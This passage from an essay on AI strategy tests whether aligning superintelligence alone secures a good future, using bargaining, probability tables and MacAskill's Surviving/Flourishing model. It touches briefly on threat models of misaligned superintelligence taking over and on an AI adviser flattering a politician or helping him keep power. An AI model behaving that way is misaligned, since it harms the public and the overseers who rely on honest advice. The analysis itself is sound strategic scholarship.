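The example depends on how cautious countries are. If twice the resources are worth exactly twice as much to them, a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is worth the same as a 20% chance of getting all of them, so they have no reason to make a deal. Most people are more cautious than the square root implies. The square root corresponds to 0.5 on a standard scale of risk aversion, while US government guidelines for weighing costs and benefits use 1.4. At that level, a country that would still keep 1% of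 the world's resources after losing would need about an 83% chance of winning to prefer the race to a guaranteed 20%.

But those figures describe people deciding about their own money. A leader who wants his country to dominate may care more about the last few percent than the first. Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. Two equally matched countries would each value a half share at about 0.71 of the value of winning everything, so the deal fails if both believe their chance of winning is above 71%, and governments have started wars after misjudging their chances by more than that.

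Another reason to bargain early is that people may become less willing to compromise as they get richer, as MacAskill (2025) notes in *Better Futures*. Once they have met the wants that moderate wealth can satisfy, their utility may rise almost in proportion to their resources, which would make insurance worth little to them.

A signature alone wouldn't hold the winner to the deal, since by then it would have a superintelligence and the loser wouldn't. Each country would have to build the promise into its AI systems and let the other's inspectors check it while the race was still close.

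A similar chance exists within each country. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of their government. As it becomes clearer who could gain such power from AI, those people will have more reason to oppose restrictions and more means to block them.

### Who gets the help

A superintelligence that arrives in time may still not help the people who need it. Access might be limited to the leaders of AI companies or one country's elite, or it might be open to everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour wide access, except to dangerous knowledge such as how to design biological weapons, partly because a small group with sole access to superintelligent advice would be hard to hold to account.

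Even people in power might not use a superintelligent adviser. Suppose a minister has a week to decide whether to allow factories that can build copies of themselves. Her government has licensed the adviser, but her department hasn't approved it for confidential documents, so she asks an old friend from her party. Politicians can already get advice from impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty or shared beliefs.

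The adviser's character matters as well. An AI advising a politician might help with any scheme for staying in office or only with plans that benefit the public, and it might flatter him or question his assumptions. Developers already make such choices when they write the documents that describe how their models should behave, and later models could inherit those choices.

Work done now, such as collecting the data an AI would need to forecast a policy's effects, could also make AI help available sooner. If progress is ten times faster than usual, getting that help three months earlier is like getting it two and a half years earlier at today's pace.

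### What can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people should leave many problems to later AI. If AI will soon be much better at finding new drugs, a chemist searching by hand today mainly helps patients who would otherwise have to wait for the AI. They expect nanotechnology and technology for shaping people's preferences to come late in the intelligence explosion, so they see limited value in preparing for either now. They would still like a few people to become experts in them, in case these technologies affect something more urgent.

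Preparing early can also be a waste of time. Someone who tried in 1925 to prepare for the next century's inventions would have missed most of the important ones, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge. The safest preparations don't require a detailed forecast. For example, a country should be able to remove the person who controls a superintelligence, whatever the system goes on to invent.

People can leave a problem for later if nothing irreversible happens first and whoever controls the AI will still want to solve it. Finding new drugs meets both conditions, because most diseases will still be there in ten years and almost everyone will want the cures. Sharing power fails the second condition, because once somebody has won power, they will no longer want to share it.

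Some people would make a problem worse now because they expect superintelligence to fix it later. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a draft book chapter, examines the argument that society should accept more climate change in the short term to get superintelligence sooner. It finds too little reason to believe that a superintelligence able to solve major human problems is close. Even if one is close, the plan is risky, because the extra emissions are certain, while undoing the damage requires an AI that can do it and someone in control of that AI who wants it done.

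### Multiplying the conditions

Suppose researchers have a 70% chance of aligning the first superintelligence. If the delegation premise is right, the chance of a good future is also about 70%. If it is wrong, four more conditions have to hold: people share the gains fairly, states avoid a major war, nobody causes a catastrophe through misuse, and nobody seizes power permanently. If each has an 80% chance once the AI is aligned, independent of the others, the chance that everything goes well is 0.7 × 0.8⁴, or about 29%.

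These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how quickly several fairly good chances multiply into a poor one.

| Change | Chance that everything goes well |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Alignment becomes certain | 41% |
| Each of the other four conditions rises to 90% | 46% |
| The other four conditions become certain | 70% |

The conditions probably aren't independent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect success on one challenge to help with others, because a society that uses AI to reason better should make fewer mistakes of every kind. Suppose the world has a 75% chance of being competent, and each of the four conditions has a 95% chance of holding if it is and a 35% chance if it isn't. Each condition's average chance is still 80%, but the chance that all four hold rises from 41% to about 61%, and the overall chance from 29% to 43%. If the four always succeeded or failed together, the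 overall chance would be 56%.

Correlation can also lower the overall chance, because a measure that helps with one problem, such as strict limits on access to AI, may make another worse. In the worst case, the four failures never overlap, so one of them happens 80% of the time and the overall chance falls to 14%. The chance is highest if good judgment carries over from one problem to the next, but even perfect correlation among these four conditions doesn't bring it back to 70%.

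The calculation also counts an outcome as a failure if it misses even one condition. A peaceful world with excellent medicine but unfair taxes would count as a failure, though almost everybody would prefer it to extinction.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill treats the value of the future as a matter of degree. *Surviving* is the chance that humanity avoids a future of almost no value this century, such as through extinction or permanent disempowerment. *Flourishing* is how good the future would be on average if humanity survives, as a percentage of the best feasible future. Multiplying them gives the expected value of the future. He believes Surviving is above 80% and Flourishing is below 10%, and uses 80% and 10% as illustrative figures.

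| | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Survival becomes certain | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Any future people survive to see is the best feasible one | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Making survival certain adds 2 percentage points, while making the future as good as possible adds 72. On these figures, raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

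Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* cites two estimates of the risk of extinction this century: about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of unusually accurate forecasters. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16%, which covers all existential risks. Forethought concedes that its argument for aiming for flourishing doesn't work for someone who thinks doom is very likely.

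In this model, the lower of the two numbers always leaves more room for improvement. Someone who puts Surviving at 20%, but believes an aligned superintelligence would make the future 95% as good as possible, gets the opposite result to MacAskill. Making survival certain would add 76 percentage points, while perfecting the future would add only one. People who disagree about the delegation premise can therefore agree on the arithmetic but want to spend their money very differently.

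The low figure for Flourishing needs more defence than the high one for Surviving. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a future that most people would probably call a utopia. A hundred billion people are happy, free and at peace, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this world could lose most of its possible value through one mistake. For example, its people might own huge numbers of conscious digital beings whose lives were much worse than they could have been. Or they might stay near the Sun when a galaxy full of equally happy people would have been billions of times better.

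One model treats the value of the future as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. A world that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 averages 0.78, but its value is only 0.02 because one factor is close to zero. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value is about 0.03.

The model shows how one flaw could spoil a future, but not that this is likely. Its result depends on choosing the scores at random, whereas people usually cure diseases and prevent wars deliberately. If each of the five factors averaged 0.9 instead of 0.5, the expected value would be about 0.59. The factors also may not multiply. Injustice towards digital beings would be a terrible wrong, but it wouldn't obviously cancel everyone else's happiness.

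Moorhouse and MacAskill also define value in a way that many readers will find hard to accept. A future scores 10% if it is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who gives their happy, peaceful world that score must think that an 11% chance of the best feasible future, with an 89% chance of extinction, would be better than that world. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish what it makes sense to hope for from what anyone should choose, and they admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. A reader who rejects the gamble would score the peaceful world far higher, and the 36-fold difference would shrink or disappear.

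A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one can sound empty or neutral but could still be wonderful for the people living in it.

MacAskill is least sure whether anyone can improve Flourishing, so he says only that it deserves about as much priority as survival. He would aim for what he calls *viatopia*, a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can thrive, and society can still choose between many futures. He prefers this to designing the best future in advance because people today know so little about what that future would look like.

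### The best defence of the premise

The premise is most convincing if "aligned" has its strongest meaning. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guessed that if people solved every problem involved in aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want, the future would almost certainly achieve at least 95% of its potential value, though he called his numbers rough and unstable. He expected misaligned superintelligence to be catastrophic by default. He also thought that giving up superintelligence permanently would make the future far worse, because people may never solve some problems that they could solve quickly with greater intelligence.

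Soares allows that the AI might set up some protections for humanity and then return many of the choices to people, which is fairly close to MacAskill's viatopia.

He also replies to the objection about timing. People could aim one of the first AGIs at the single limited task of preventing anyone else from building a dangerous one. They would then have as long as they needed to solve the harder problem of aiming AI at whatever they ideally want. Decisions about wealth, space and government could also wait.

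But his 95% follows almost entirely from the definition. If the superintelligence is aimed at what people would ideally want, and they would want a fair distribution, then an unfair one means somebody aimed it wrongly. The four political problems are now part of alignment, so somebody still has to decide whose wishes count and what to do when those wishes conflict.

The systems that companies call aligned will probably fall well short of this standard. A company can collect millions of examples of good emails and working code, and its customers will pay for an AI that produces more of them. It has no comparable examples of a just society, and fewer customers would pay for one. The 70% chance in the calculation above may be reasonable for an AI that follows instructions and doesn't try to take over, but it would be very optimistic for one that reliably does what humanity would ideally want.

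Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly even if it obeyed. An ant that could give people orders might ask for sugar, but it couldn't say anything useful about what they should do with a hospital. People might likewise struggle to say what they want from an AI whose options they can't understand. The AI could explain the options, but people would then depend on its choice of what to explain.

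Soares's limited first task also creates a single holder of power. An AI that can stop every company and government from building a rival gives enormous power to whoever assigned it that task, and everyone else has to trust them for as long as the pause lasts. The plan gives people more time to deal with the other problems, but they have to solve much of the governance problem before it starts.

The defence is still right that alignment matters enormously. If a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, plans for sharing wealth are worthless without alignment. In the 29% example, raising the chance of alignment by one percentage point raises the chance that everything goes well by about 0.41 points, compared with 0.36 for any one of the other conditions. Someone with the right skills could reasonably spend a career on alignment. But these figures are little reason for everybody to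 work on it, particularly if the other four problems have had less attention and are easier to improve.

### Three ways to weaken the premise

The case of the selfish committee suggests that the outcomes most likely to survive are those that nearly everyone wants and that require almost no sacrifice to share.

Disagreement about the AI's target might do less damage than it seems to, because people with different values can trade. MacAskill points out that people with some moral views could get nearly everything they want with a small fraction of the available resources, so satisfying them would take very little from everyone else. For example, if a village wants to keep its valley unchanged for ever, people who want to settle the galaxy can easily agree.

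Trade requires many different people to have something to bargain with, so it works badly if a few hold all the power. Trade also gives people a reason to make threats. If 1% of all resources goes to carrying out the worst possible threats, and harm counts a hundred times as much as an equal amount of good, the harm outweighs everything the other 99% could achieve.

The table applies each of the three weakenings to the main good outcomes.

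| Good outcome | Partial alignment | Contested alignment | Single holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cures | Mostly survive | Survive, except those that change what a human life is | Survive, but the holder can withhold them |
| Cheap goods | Mostly survive | Survive | Probably survive, on the holder's terms |
| A fair distribution | Survives only if the AI's goal includes fairness, or for people an aligned AI represents | Depends on who sets the target | Depends on the holder's goodwill |
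| Peace between states | Survives under one dominant AI, otherwise depends on a bargain | At risk before the handoff, secure under one guardian afterwards | Survives, but other states lose their independence |
| Protection from misuse | Poor if misaligned AIs help criminals | Mostly survives | Survives, except against the holder |
| Self-government | At risk if the AI's goal leaves out freedom | Survives if people can still change the target | Disappears, or survives only as a show |
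| The chance to correct mistakes | Survives only while people can notice a fault and change the AI | Disappears if one group fixes its target permanently | Survives only if the holder allows it |
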